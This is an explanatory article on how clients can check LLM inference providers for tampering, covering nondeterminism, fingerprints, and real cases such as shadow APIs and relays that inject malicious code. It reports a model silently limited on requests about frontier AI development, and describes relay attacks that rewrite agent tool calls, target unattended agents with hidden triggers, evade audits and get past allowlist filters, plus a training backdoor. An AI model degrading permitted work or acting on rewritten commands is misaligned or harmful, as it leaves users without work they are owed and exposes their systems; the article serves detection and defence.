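# Verifying the Outputs of Untrusted AI Inference Providers and Deterring Tampering

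## What a client of a remote AI model can and cannot check

Inference means running a trained AI model on new input. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, need expensive processors for inference, so most people and companies rent it as a service. They send text over the internet to a provider, which runs the model on remote computers and returns its outputs. The client is the person, company or program that sends the request and relies on the output.

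A client sees little of what happens on the provider's computers. Tampering is any deliberate, undisclosed departure from the computation that the provider promised. For example, a provider might answer every request with a cheaper model, or alter only a few replies to one company. Researchers have proposed many ways to detect tampering. Some argue that the risk of detection is enough to keep providers honest, because those caught would lose money, customers or legal standing. How well detection and deterrence can work depends on what evidence a client can get, which in turn depends on how an LLM produces text.

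### From prompt to reply

The provider's software usually puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the client may never see, before the client's text, which is called the prompt. A program then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model is a very long calculation, mostly matrix multiplication, that uses billions of stored constants called weights or parameters. It takes the sequence of tokens so far and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens that fit better as the next one get higher logits.

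Choosing a token from the logits is a separate step, sampling. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability of picking that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. Suppose two tokens have logits 2 and 1. At $T = 1$ the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second, and at $T = 0.5$ about 7.4 times. At $T = 0$ the software takes the highest logit every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

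When the temperature is above zero, the software picks each token using random numbers, which a computer generates by a fixed procedure from a starting value called the seed. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern inference software uses the seed to generate a noise term $g_i$ for each candidate token, then picks the token with the largest $\ell_i + T g_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the token's logit and $T$ is the temperature. The same logits and seed therefore give the same token. The software appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one, until the reply is complete.

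A client always receives the text of the reply, but little else reliably. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, lists options to set a temperature from 0 to 2 and to return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the $p_i$, for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Log-probabilities are good evidence because they cover likely tokens that the model didn't choose as well as the one it did. But support for them varies by model and is shrinking. In a survey of closed models, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. The migration rules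 in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* require developers to drop both temperature and log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off.

Clients also cannot always see a model's reasoning tokens, in which it writes out its intermediate working. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* confirms that clients cannot see these tokens through the interface, although they take up room in the model's context and clients pay for them. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* describes most models as returning them, with OpenAI's o-series among the exceptions. The visible answer depends on the reasoning tokens as well as the prompt, so when they are hidden, even someone who owned a copy of the model could not recompute the answer.

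### Weights, precision and intermediaries

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen families. A client can therefore run a prompt and its reply through a trusted copy and check whether the reply is consistent with the model, a method known as replay. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so an outsider can compare the service's replies only with its own earlier behaviour.

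An open model's name doesn't fully specify the computation, because providers can run the same model at different precision. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits to cut costs. A weight commonly takes 16 bits, while the INT8 format uses eight. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, and the software maps that range onto the whole numbers from −127 to 127, a weight of 0.3172 becomes 40, which stands for 0.3150. The error is small, and the weights take half the memory, so those of a 70-billion-parameter model shrink from about 140 gigabytes to 70. A provider that discloses the lower precision is selling a cheaper product, but Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, count undisclosed quantization among the practical ways to cheat, since it lowers costs and changes the distribution of outputs only slightly.

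A client learns little by asking a model what it is. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, most replies followed the prompt, though some models occasionally contradicted it. Whoever controls the system prompt can therefore largely control how a model identifies itself.

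Many clients, especially coding agents, reach the provider through a relay (also called a router or reseller), a service that forwards requests to one or more providers and handles keys and billing. Web traffic is normally encrypted from end to end, but as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the client's encrypted session ends at the relay, which opens a second one to the provider. The relay's operator can therefore read and rewrite both the prompt and the reply in plain text. The client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute, and if a reply looks wrong, the client cannot tell which of the two companies changed it.

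### Why the same request can give different text

A client can send the same request twice, or to two providers, and compare the responses. Honest runs will differ under random sampling, and they often differ at temperature 0 too.

Rounding causes this. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, with three digits, adding 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1230, because 1234 rounds back to 1230 after each addition. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

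The order of the additions changes from one run to the next mainly because the batch size changes. He showed that the unpredictable sequence in which the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish, a common explanation, is mostly not the cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU a thousand times gives the same bits each time. To use the hardware well, a server processes requests from many clients together, and the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide long sums differently for different batch sizes. With few requests, for instance, a kernel may split one sum across several cores that would otherwise sit idle. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the last digits of one client's logits depend on how many other people are using the service.

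This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, because the top candidate leads by a wide margin. Occasionally two candidates are nearly level, and then it can change the choice. He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

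Once such a flip changes a token, the model is continuing a different text, and the outputs diverge quickly. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests on a smaller Llama model, first one at a time and then under ordinary batching. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost no consecutive tokens matched after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs also causes significant differences. These are worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

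OpenAI and Microsoft do not promise that identical requests will get identical replies. OpenAI's interface has a seed setting, now marked as deprecated, with the warning that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft gives a similar warning and adds that longer replies vary more. A client therefore cannot infer tampering from two different replies to the same request, because an honest service routinely produces such differences.

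### Kernels that ignore the batch size

To fix this, He rewrote the kernels so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, but generation was slower. A test job of 1,000 short replies on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to one kernel. Gond and colleagues measured a worse case on SGLang, a widely used inference program. Eleven simultaneous requests ran at 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but at about 415 when just one of them required determinism, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way, rechecks them in blocks of fixed shape, and redoes any that fail. *CoRun* (2026) takes a related approach, using padding and scheduling instead of a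 full set of new kernels.

The open-source inference engines SGLang and vLLM now both ship a deterministic mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the logits in these modes stay bit-for-bit identical when the server changes the batch, splits long prompts differently, reuses stored intermediate results, or reads a given text all at once instead of generating it token by token. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. The paper's own engine, which has a formal proof of determinism, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

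Even perfect reproducibility of this kind holds only for a fixed model and deployment. Changing the GPU or the software version may change the output bits, so two honest providers with different machines may still produce different results. Determinism is also separate from correctness, as Qin and colleagues point out. A server could run a quantized substitute for the model and still produce perfectly repeatable outputs.

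### Why checking costs less than generating

An LLM generates tokens one at a time because each new token is part of the input for the next. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 successive runs of the model, and in each run the processor must fetch the weights from memory to produce one token per request. Someone checking a finished reply already has all 1,000 tokens. Since the logits at each position depend only on the tokens before it, the checker can compute them for every position in one parallel pass over the prompt and reply, then check whether each token in the reply is the one the model would have picked.

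Servers use the same parallel pass, called prefill, to process a prompt before generating a reply. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of generation in practice, while Gond and colleagues call it one to two orders of magnitude more efficient. The ratio probably depends on how full the server's batches are during generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists a lower price for input tokens ($10 per million) than for output tokens ($50 per million), though price is an imperfect guide to cost. At Karvonen and colleagues' more cautious ratio, checking every reply would add between a fifth and a third to the computing bill.

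However, the parallel pass is a different execution from the one that produced the text, so its logits can differ. In tests by Qin and colleagues, some deterministic modes did worst on this comparison. On Llama3.1-8B, one SGLang configuration gave matching logits in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a text and generating it. Unless the software rules out such differences, a checker has to allow for some numerical noise.

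### Commitments and fingerprints

Checks after the fact also need a record that the provider cannot change without detection. A commitment is a short value, published in advance, that fixes data without revealing it. It is usually made with a cryptographic hash, a public function that turns any amount of data into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. Suppose a provider wants to show that it did not pick its sampling seed after reading the prompt. Before receiving the prompt, it publishes the hash of "seed 8317" followed by a long random string. Afterwards it reveals the seed and the random string, and the client recomputes the hash, which would differ if the provider had changed the seed. Without the random string, a client could hash every likely seed and learn the choice early. A provider can commit to a file of model weights in the same way, but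 the hash would not show that this file produced any given reply.

A hash changes completely if one bit of its input changes, so it can't be used to compare logits, whose last digits differ between honest runs. A fingerprint, which is a short record of a model's behaviour or internal state used to recognise the model later, tolerates these small differences. Suppose that at some token the model's last layer holds the five numbers 0.2, −3.1, 0.7, 5.4 and −0.1. The provider sends only the positions and values of the two largest in magnitude: fourth, 5.4, and second, −3.1. A checker running the same model might get 5.38 and −3.12 in the same positions, which is close enough to accept, whereas a different model would probably have its largest numbers elsewhere. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and TOPLOC, one of the schemes that Karvonen and colleagues compare, keeps the top 128. Such fingerprints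 typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token to the traffic.

Despite its name, the system_fingerprint field in OpenAI's interface is a label that the provider writes to identify the backend configuration that served the request.

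## Kinds of tampering: constant or selective, for savings or for harm

A provider can change the system prompt, the weights, the arithmetic precision, the choice of tokens or the finished text before returning a reply. Whether a change counts as tampering depends on what the provider promised. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for cryptographic proofs of inference, would have providers commit to the weights, their number formats, any hidden prompts and the sampling rule. An output is honest if it comes from running the promised configuration on the client's request and reaches the client unaltered. Any deliberate, undisclosed departure from that process is tampering, whoever makes it.

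A client usually has only a model name, a price and some terms of service, and has to infer what else the service promises. Wang (2026) observes in *NanoZK* that contracts are currently the only deterrent against providers swapping in a cheaper model or returning an output that the promised model did not compute.

Cai and colleagues define honesty statistically. They call a provider honest if $P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x)$ for every prompt $x$ and reply $y$, where $P_{\text{spec}}$ is the probability that the promised model answers $x$ with $y$ and $P_{\text{actual}}$ is the probability that the service does. The definition covers unintentional substitutions as well as intentional ones, which suits an auditor, who sees samples and cannot observe intent. But it cannot determine whether a particular reply is honest, because under random sampling the promised model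 could have produced almost any text with some small probability. Tampering concerns how a single reply was produced, so altering even one output in a million counts as tampering.

### Who tampers, and how often

An employee acting alone can tamper with a model's outputs, as can the provider as a company. In February 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. Users found the change because xAI left Grok's system prompts open to review. Three months later xAI blamed a second unauthorized change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

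Intruders are a separate threat. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers compromised servers and malicious code inside the inference software. Its simulated attacker looks for changes to the model's internal calculation that alter the answer's meaning but barely move the largest numbers in the last layer, which a fingerprint would record. Intruders can also attack relays. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that in March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a relay program, where it could access every request and response on the affected systems.

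A relay's operator can rewrite prompts and replies without breaking in. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Middleman Delivers* that the operator can also switch to another model and misstate the number of tokens used. Deterrence depends on who is tampering, because a company that loses customers over a scandal has a reason to prevent the next one, while an intruder loses nothing when the provider's reputation suffers.

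Tampering also varies in frequency. It may be constant, as when a provider serves every client a quantized model. It may affect a random share of outputs, the tampering rate $q$. In that case the client receives a mixture:

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = (1-q)\,P_{\text{spec}} + q\,P_{\text{alt}}$$

where $P_{\text{alt}}$ is the distribution of the substitute's replies. The mixture changes the probability of any given reply, or any set of replies, by at most $q$. Lowering $q$ therefore makes the tampering harder to see in statistics. Cai and colleagues note that a provider could lower the substitution rate whenever incoming prompts look like an audit.

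Finally, tampering may depend on a condition. Help Net Security describes one relay that altered instructions only after 50 earlier requests, and another that targeted sessions in which the client's software ran commands without asking a person. Wu and colleagues assume that a relay's behaviour can also vary by account or by prompt. The average rate of tampering is of little use here, because a client who meets the condition may find every reply altered while all others get honest service. An auditor whose requests never meet the condition will see nothing wrong, however many they send.

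### Cheats that save money

Running a model costs much less when the model is smaller or its numbers are less precise, so Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, calls the incentive to substitute structural. Song's catalogue of money-saving cheats has seven entries:

- Model substitution. The provider answers with a smaller or older model, or with one that learned to imitate the promised model's outputs. It may do so only when its servers are busy. Since the arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about a ninth of the work of a 70-billion-parameter one.
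- Quantization. Besides the weights, a provider can store at lower precision the intermediate results that the model keeps for earlier tokens. This frees memory, so one server can handle more requests at a time.
- Skipped layers and similar cuts. Leaving out eight of a model's 80 layers saves about a tenth of the work. Many large models also contain groups of weights called experts and use only a few of them for each token, and a provider can make the model use fewer still.
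- Truncated context. If a conversation runs to 100,000 tokens and the model reads only the last 20,000, the provider avoids at least four fifths of the work of processing the prompt. The client may notice only when an answer depends on something in the missing part.
- A changed hidden configuration. The provider uses a different system prompt, or sets the model to reason less before answering.
- Unverified drafts. In speculative decoding, a legitimate way to speed up generation, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one parallel pass. Done properly, this gives text with the same probabilities as the large model alone. A cheating provider omits the check and sends the small model's draft.
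- Cached replies. The provider returns a stored answer to an earlier request that was identical or merely similar.

Some of these are normal practice when the client has agreed to them. Wu and colleagues count caching and accepted fallbacks to another model as ordinary parts of a relay's service.

A provider that cheats to save money gains only a small saving on each output. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models this saving as a computing cost $\Delta$ avoided per query. Over $N$ queries, a provider that cheats on a share $q$ of them gains $qN\Delta$, so it has to cheat often for the total to matter. Song points out that cheating occasionally also has a fixed cost, because a provider that switches between two models must keep both loaded.

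The same arithmetic limits how far a provider can go to avoid detection if its aim is to save money. Bruckner distinguishes providers that substitute another model blindly, those that recognise known test prompts and answer them with the real model, and those that try to reproduce the real model's answer probabilities on any prompt. Bruckner dismisses the last strategy because a provider that succeeded would in effect be running the promised model. That reasoning holds for a provider that only wants to avoid the cost of the promised model, but not for one willing to pay for it.

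Providers can also tamper to raise revenue. Clients usually pay by the token, so a provider earns more if it makes the promised model write longer replies. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops five ways to do this, including a hidden instruction to elaborate, a fixed phrase placed before every query, and extra training. Each made replies more than ten times as long on average across four open-weight models, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. Their definition covers any undisclosed intervention that increases billable output, even if the provider describes it as an improvement. A provider that runs the promised computation but bills for tokens it never generated is overcharging without tampering with the output.

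### Changes aimed at one client

A targeted tamperer gains from what the client does with the output. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists these possible aims: steering a client's decisions, spreading misinformation, and stealing or corrupting data.

Changing one line of code can be enough to cause harm. Suppose a coding assistant tells a client to install a software package called "requests", and an attacker changes the name to "reqeusts", under which they have published malicious software, but leaves the rest of the reply as the model wrote it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) treats injection aimed at such dependencies, the outside packages a program needs, as a separate class of attack by relays. The study found that nine of the 428 relays tested injected malicious code.

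Tampering can also alter a tool call, a structured message from the model that directs the client's software to take an action, such as running a command or sending a payment. An AI agent is a model that acts through such calls, which its software executes before returning the results to the model. If someone changes the account number in a payment, the message is still in a valid format, so the software will normally accept it. Xie and colleagues note that the harm then depends on what the agent's tools can reach.

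A tamperer may be able to change a recommendation without editing anything. Suppose a company asks a model to choose among three suppliers, and the promised model would pick supplier B in 20% of runs. A provider with a stake in supplier B can run the model repeatedly and send the first reply that picks B, which takes five runs on average. The promised model generates every word of that reply, and the provider tampers only by choosing which reply to send, having promised to send the first one generated.

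In all these cases the provider can run the honest model in full for every request, so evidence that it did the work isn't evidence against tampering. Song explicitly says that FlashProve-Next doesn't protect against small changes to output tokens or sampling when the provider has already run the full computation. More people could also gain from targeted tampering. An employee or intruder doesn't pay the provider's computing bill, so they gain nothing by reducing it, but they could profit from a diverted payment.

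### One million requests

A hypothetical provider answers one million requests. Computing a reply costs it 1 cent with the promised model and 0.2 cents with a cheaper one, so each substitution saves 0.8 cents. In one scenario, the provider uses the cheaper model for a random 30% of its replies. In another, it runs the promised model every time and then alters ten replies to clients of its choice.

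| | 30% substitution | Ten altered outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered outputs | 300,000 | 10 |
| Tampering rate $q$ | 0.3 | 0.00001 |
| Computing bill (honest: $10,000) | $7,600 | $10,000 |
| Gain from tampering | $2,400 | depends on how clients use the ten outputs |
| Tampered outputs expected in a random 100 | 30 | 0.001 |

If the cost-saver cut back to ten substitutions to avoid notice, it would save only 8 cents. The targeted tamperer can match the cost-saver's original $2,400 with ten altered replies if each brings in $240, which is 30,000 times the saving from one substitution. One diverted payment or one stolen password to a company's servers could be worth far more than $240.

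The motive for tampering therefore matters more than who does it or the rate alone, because it largely determines what rate is worthwhile. A random sample of 100 replies will almost certainly include many that the first provider tampered with, but has only about a one in 1,000 chance of including any that the second did. Either provider might be what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party willing to cheat but reluctant to be caught, though the second has much less reason to expect detection.

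### Hard cases

An accidental bug can look like tampering from the outside. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that its quality had dropped. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 because some users faced very long waits, and had shipped a buggy caching change on March 26. By Anthropic's account, it also added an instruction to be less wordy on April 16, which hurt code quality. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and the company's internal tests did not reproduce it at first.

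The bug was unintentional, so it falls outside the definition. The other two changes were deliberate, and whether they count depends on what Anthropic had promised and told users about its default settings. A bug can become tampering later if the provider discovers it, sees that it saves money and quietly leaves it in place, because the departure is then deliberate.

Whether undisclosed 8-bit serving is tampering depends on what clients expect from a model's name. If the developer published 16-bit weights and the provider advertises the model by name alone, most clients would expect those weights, and serving a rounded copy without saying so is tampering. A provider could reply that it never promised any particular precision, but that reply is weaker if the provider knows that clients compare services by published test scores for the full-precision model. Bruckner notes that companies which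 route requests among many providers acknowledge that those providers use different precisions. Clients can learn from such a general statement that precision varies, but not which version answered a given request.

A fallback to a weaker model is not tampering if the client knows about it. When automated checks flag a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models as risky, for example for offensive hacking, a less capable Opus model may answer instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice, the reply is labeled with the model that wrote it, and the company charges that model's rates. API developers have to opt in. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* discloses that OpenAI similarly rerouted suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2, but in-product notifications were still under development.

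Anthropic's earlier policy for Fable 5 was harder to classify. When the model came out in June 2026, its system card, the public document describing its behaviour and risks, disclosed that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on some requests about developing frontier AI models, without showing users when it did so. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company made these interventions visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Before that, a careful reader of the system card knew that some replies were deliberately worse but could not tell which. Such disclosure does little to help a client that relies on a particular reply, so the altered replies are better treated as tampered outputs even though the policy was public.

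Adding a hidden advertising prompt is also tampering. Suppose the provider adds an instruction to recommend a sponsor's products whenever they are relevant. The provider still runs the promised weights in full, and the instruction may be present in every request, so this is constant tampering for gain from the client's decisions. A provider can fairly keep instructions about tone or safety private, because clients expect them, but a client asking for product advice has reason to assume that no sponsor has paid for the answer. Whether verification catches the advertisement depends on what the provider originally promised. In Song's approach, the provider commits to its hidden prompt without revealing it, so the proof would succeed if the advertisement was in the prompt from the start.

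In the last case, the promised model's own weights are biased. Jin and colleagues describe a malicious employee who adds training examples that make the model misbehave when a particular phrase appears, then deletes the examples after training. Clients who don't know the phrase cannot detect this behaviour, known as a backdoor. The promised computation runs unchanged, so this is not tampering with inference, and the model passes every check that the right model ran. A trusted copy has the same bias and would give the same answer. With an open-weight model, outsiders can at least study the weights. A company that trains and serves its own closed model could build in a bias before it commits to the weights, although it would have to choose its target or trigger in advance.

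## Tampering found in real services

Most documented tampering comes from cheap relay services that resell access to well-known models. In other cases, an intruder or an employee changed what a provider served.

### Resold GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models

People in China, Russia and Iran cannot use OpenAI's interface directly, and official prices are too high for many students and researchers. Unofficial relays sell access to the same models more cheaply and without regional limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a relay a shadow API if it sells access through its own accounts and does not document where it sends requests. OpenRouter does not count as one because it discloses its routing.

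To find these services, the researchers started with the code published with papers at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used LLM services, 21 called a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of these APIs and found more projects and services, for a total of 17 services used in 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

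From September to December 2025, the team compared three popular shadow APIs with the official services on eight models. The official Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions from MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam. The same model scored about 37% through each shadow API, up to 47.21 percentage points lower. On a legal test, its scores were 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs. Most other gaps were smaller. On mathematics and science questions, one service averaged 2.64 points below the official scores, and the other two averaged 6.46 and 9.81 points below.

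The team also tried to identify the models from their replies using LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of prompts and matches the answers against a database of known models. They tested 24 endpoints, each of them one model at one service, and 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its replies looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Two services sold DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a problem before answering, but their replies matched DeepSeek-Chat, which does not.

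The 47-point gap and the 11 failed identity checks are mostly separate problems. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check at all three services despite its sharp drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money. But the three services also agreed with the official answers on MedQA at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. A shared supplier or a shared default setting in their software could explain that just as well as three separate decisions to cheat could. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source relay software, mostly one program and an offshoot of it.

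The identity failures are also uncertain. On endpoints the researchers built themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would fail by mistake. However, the trial covered only three advertised models, and some of the matches in the real audit look doubtful. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose replies matched GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, yet both scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33%. So either LLMmap misidentified the model or the services sent different requests to different models. In four other mismatches, the replies matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so saving money seems an unlikely motive.

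The 45.83% is therefore the share of endpoints that did not behave like the advertised model. The share that deliberately substituted another model could be lower. It could also be higher, because a substitute that performs similarly can go undetected. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and fell well behind only on AIME. The researchers did not contact the operators, in case this led them to change their behaviour, so the study has no explanation from them.

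Across the 24 endpoints, a higher price relative to the official one did not predict a smaller loss of accuracy, though the sample is small. The results cover only three of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the team wrote up its findings.

### Relays that rewrote commands

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 relays from online marketplaces and shops, collected 400 free ones from public communities, and caught nine injecting malicious code, which is more dangerous than selling a cheaper model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), which draws on the full paper, explains that the researchers opened an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little damage. They let the agent execute every command the relay returned and watched for unexpected network connections,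 file changes and new processes.

A relay counted as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package. One of the 28 paid relays (3.6%) and eight of the free ones (2%) met this standard. The paid figure is very uncertain because a single case in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

The two relays with hidden triggers were both free. One waited for 50 requests, so a customer who tried it with ten would have seen no tampering. The other targeted agents running commands without approval, a setting users call YOLO mode, and acted only on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go, so a tester who worked in Python would have received unaltered replies. Targeting YOLO mode makes the attack more likely to succeed, because nobody reads the altered command before it runs. Liu and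 colleagues warn that some of the other 419 relays may have had triggers that their tests never met, so nine is the minimum number of relays that tampered.

The researchers also sent login credentials for Amazon's cloud service through the relays as bait and waited to see whether anyone used them. Someone used the credentials sent through 17 of the free relays, and one relay emptied a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. Stealing credentials doesn't change the reply, so it isn't tampering, but it suggests that more operators were willing to abuse their position than the nine injections indicate.

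A client may also depend on unknown relays, because one relay can buy its access from another. The researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without approval, so whoever controlled the decoys could have made the client's computer run an inserted command without needing a hidden trigger.

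The client software offered little protection. The team tested four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, and none checked whether a tool call had been changed in transit. They could not easily have done so, since no major provider signed its tool calls. A filter that allowed only approved websites and software packages blocked every injection in the researchers' own test set and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter could put the malicious code on an approved site, and in a further test this bypassed the filter every time.

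The study drew its relays mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, so its 2% figure is a poor guide to the large cloud platforms. It is unknown how long the nine relays had been injecting code before the tests, or whether any customer had noticed.

### A model swapped by an intruder

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and hosts open-weight models, disclosed on November 19, 2026 that someone had broken into one of its services. According to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the intruder replaced a deployment of the DeepSeek model with an "abliterated" copy, a version modified to refuse few or no requests. The copy answered customers for 53 hours, from 01:24 UTC on November 8 to 06:35 UTC on November 10.

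The intruder used publicly available weights and left the rest of the serving setup as it was. When Prime Intellect tested the copy afterwards, it did as well as the original on GPQA and on τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools. Its refusals of harmful requests had almost disappeared:

| Set of harmful prompts | Refused by the original | Refused by the copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
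| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

A client that monitored only the quality of answers would have seen nothing wrong. Ten of the JailbreakBench prompts would have been enough to expose the swap, but few clients regularly send their provider harmful requests. The swap mattered most to clients that relied on the model to refuse such requests. For example, a company with a public chatbot might have had no other safeguard to stop users from getting instructions for making a weapon.

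The tampering was constant, since every request to the affected deployment got the modified model. It offered no obvious saving, because the copy had the same design as the original and should have cost about as much to run. Prime Intellect does not explain what the intruder wanted, who discovered the swap or how. It contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period. The company could not review the outputs itself because it does not log requests. That policy protects customers' privacy, but it means only the customers have any record of what the modified model wrote.

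### Kimi K2 at different hosts

Providers that serve the same open-weight model often return noticeably different results, and it is hard to tell whether the cause is cheating or poor engineering. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 models, began testing the models on other companies' services after users complained about faulty tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own service.

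Its main measure is whether the two services make tool calls in response to the same requests. Let $P$ be the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and $R$ the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

so a host loses points both for extra calls and for missing ones. Even Moonshot's service doesn't score 100% against itself, because the model samples at random. In repeated runs it averaged 76% for the K2 Thinking model and 84% for an earlier one, K2-0905. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 73% and 80% respectively. A second measure is the share of tool calls that have the required format, without which the client's software may be unable to execute them.

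Moonshot's latest host-by-host results date from November 15, 2025. These are some of them:

| Model | Service | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls made | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | baseline | 1,958 | 100% |
| | Fireworks | at least 73% | 1,703 | 100% |
| | Together | at least 73% | 1,893 | 84.63% |
| | Chutes | 68.10% | 3,657 | 83.05% |
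| K2-0905 | Moonshot | baseline | 1,274 | 100% |
| | vLLM software | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| | Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| | Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| | Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

Two of 11 commercial hosts fell below Moonshot's threshold for K2 Thinking, and two of 12 did for K2-0905. The formatting errors were more widespread but probably innocent in most cases. Moonshot also tested vLLM and SGLang, the open-source programs that many hosts use, and only 76% and 73% of their K2-0905 calls had the right format. Four commercial hosts scored about 72 or 73%, about what they would score using the standard software unchanged. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on K2-0905, in which tool calling was "broken" until the author started fixing it. Moonshot advises hosts to update their software, correct the labels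 on earlier tool calls and force the model's output into the required format.

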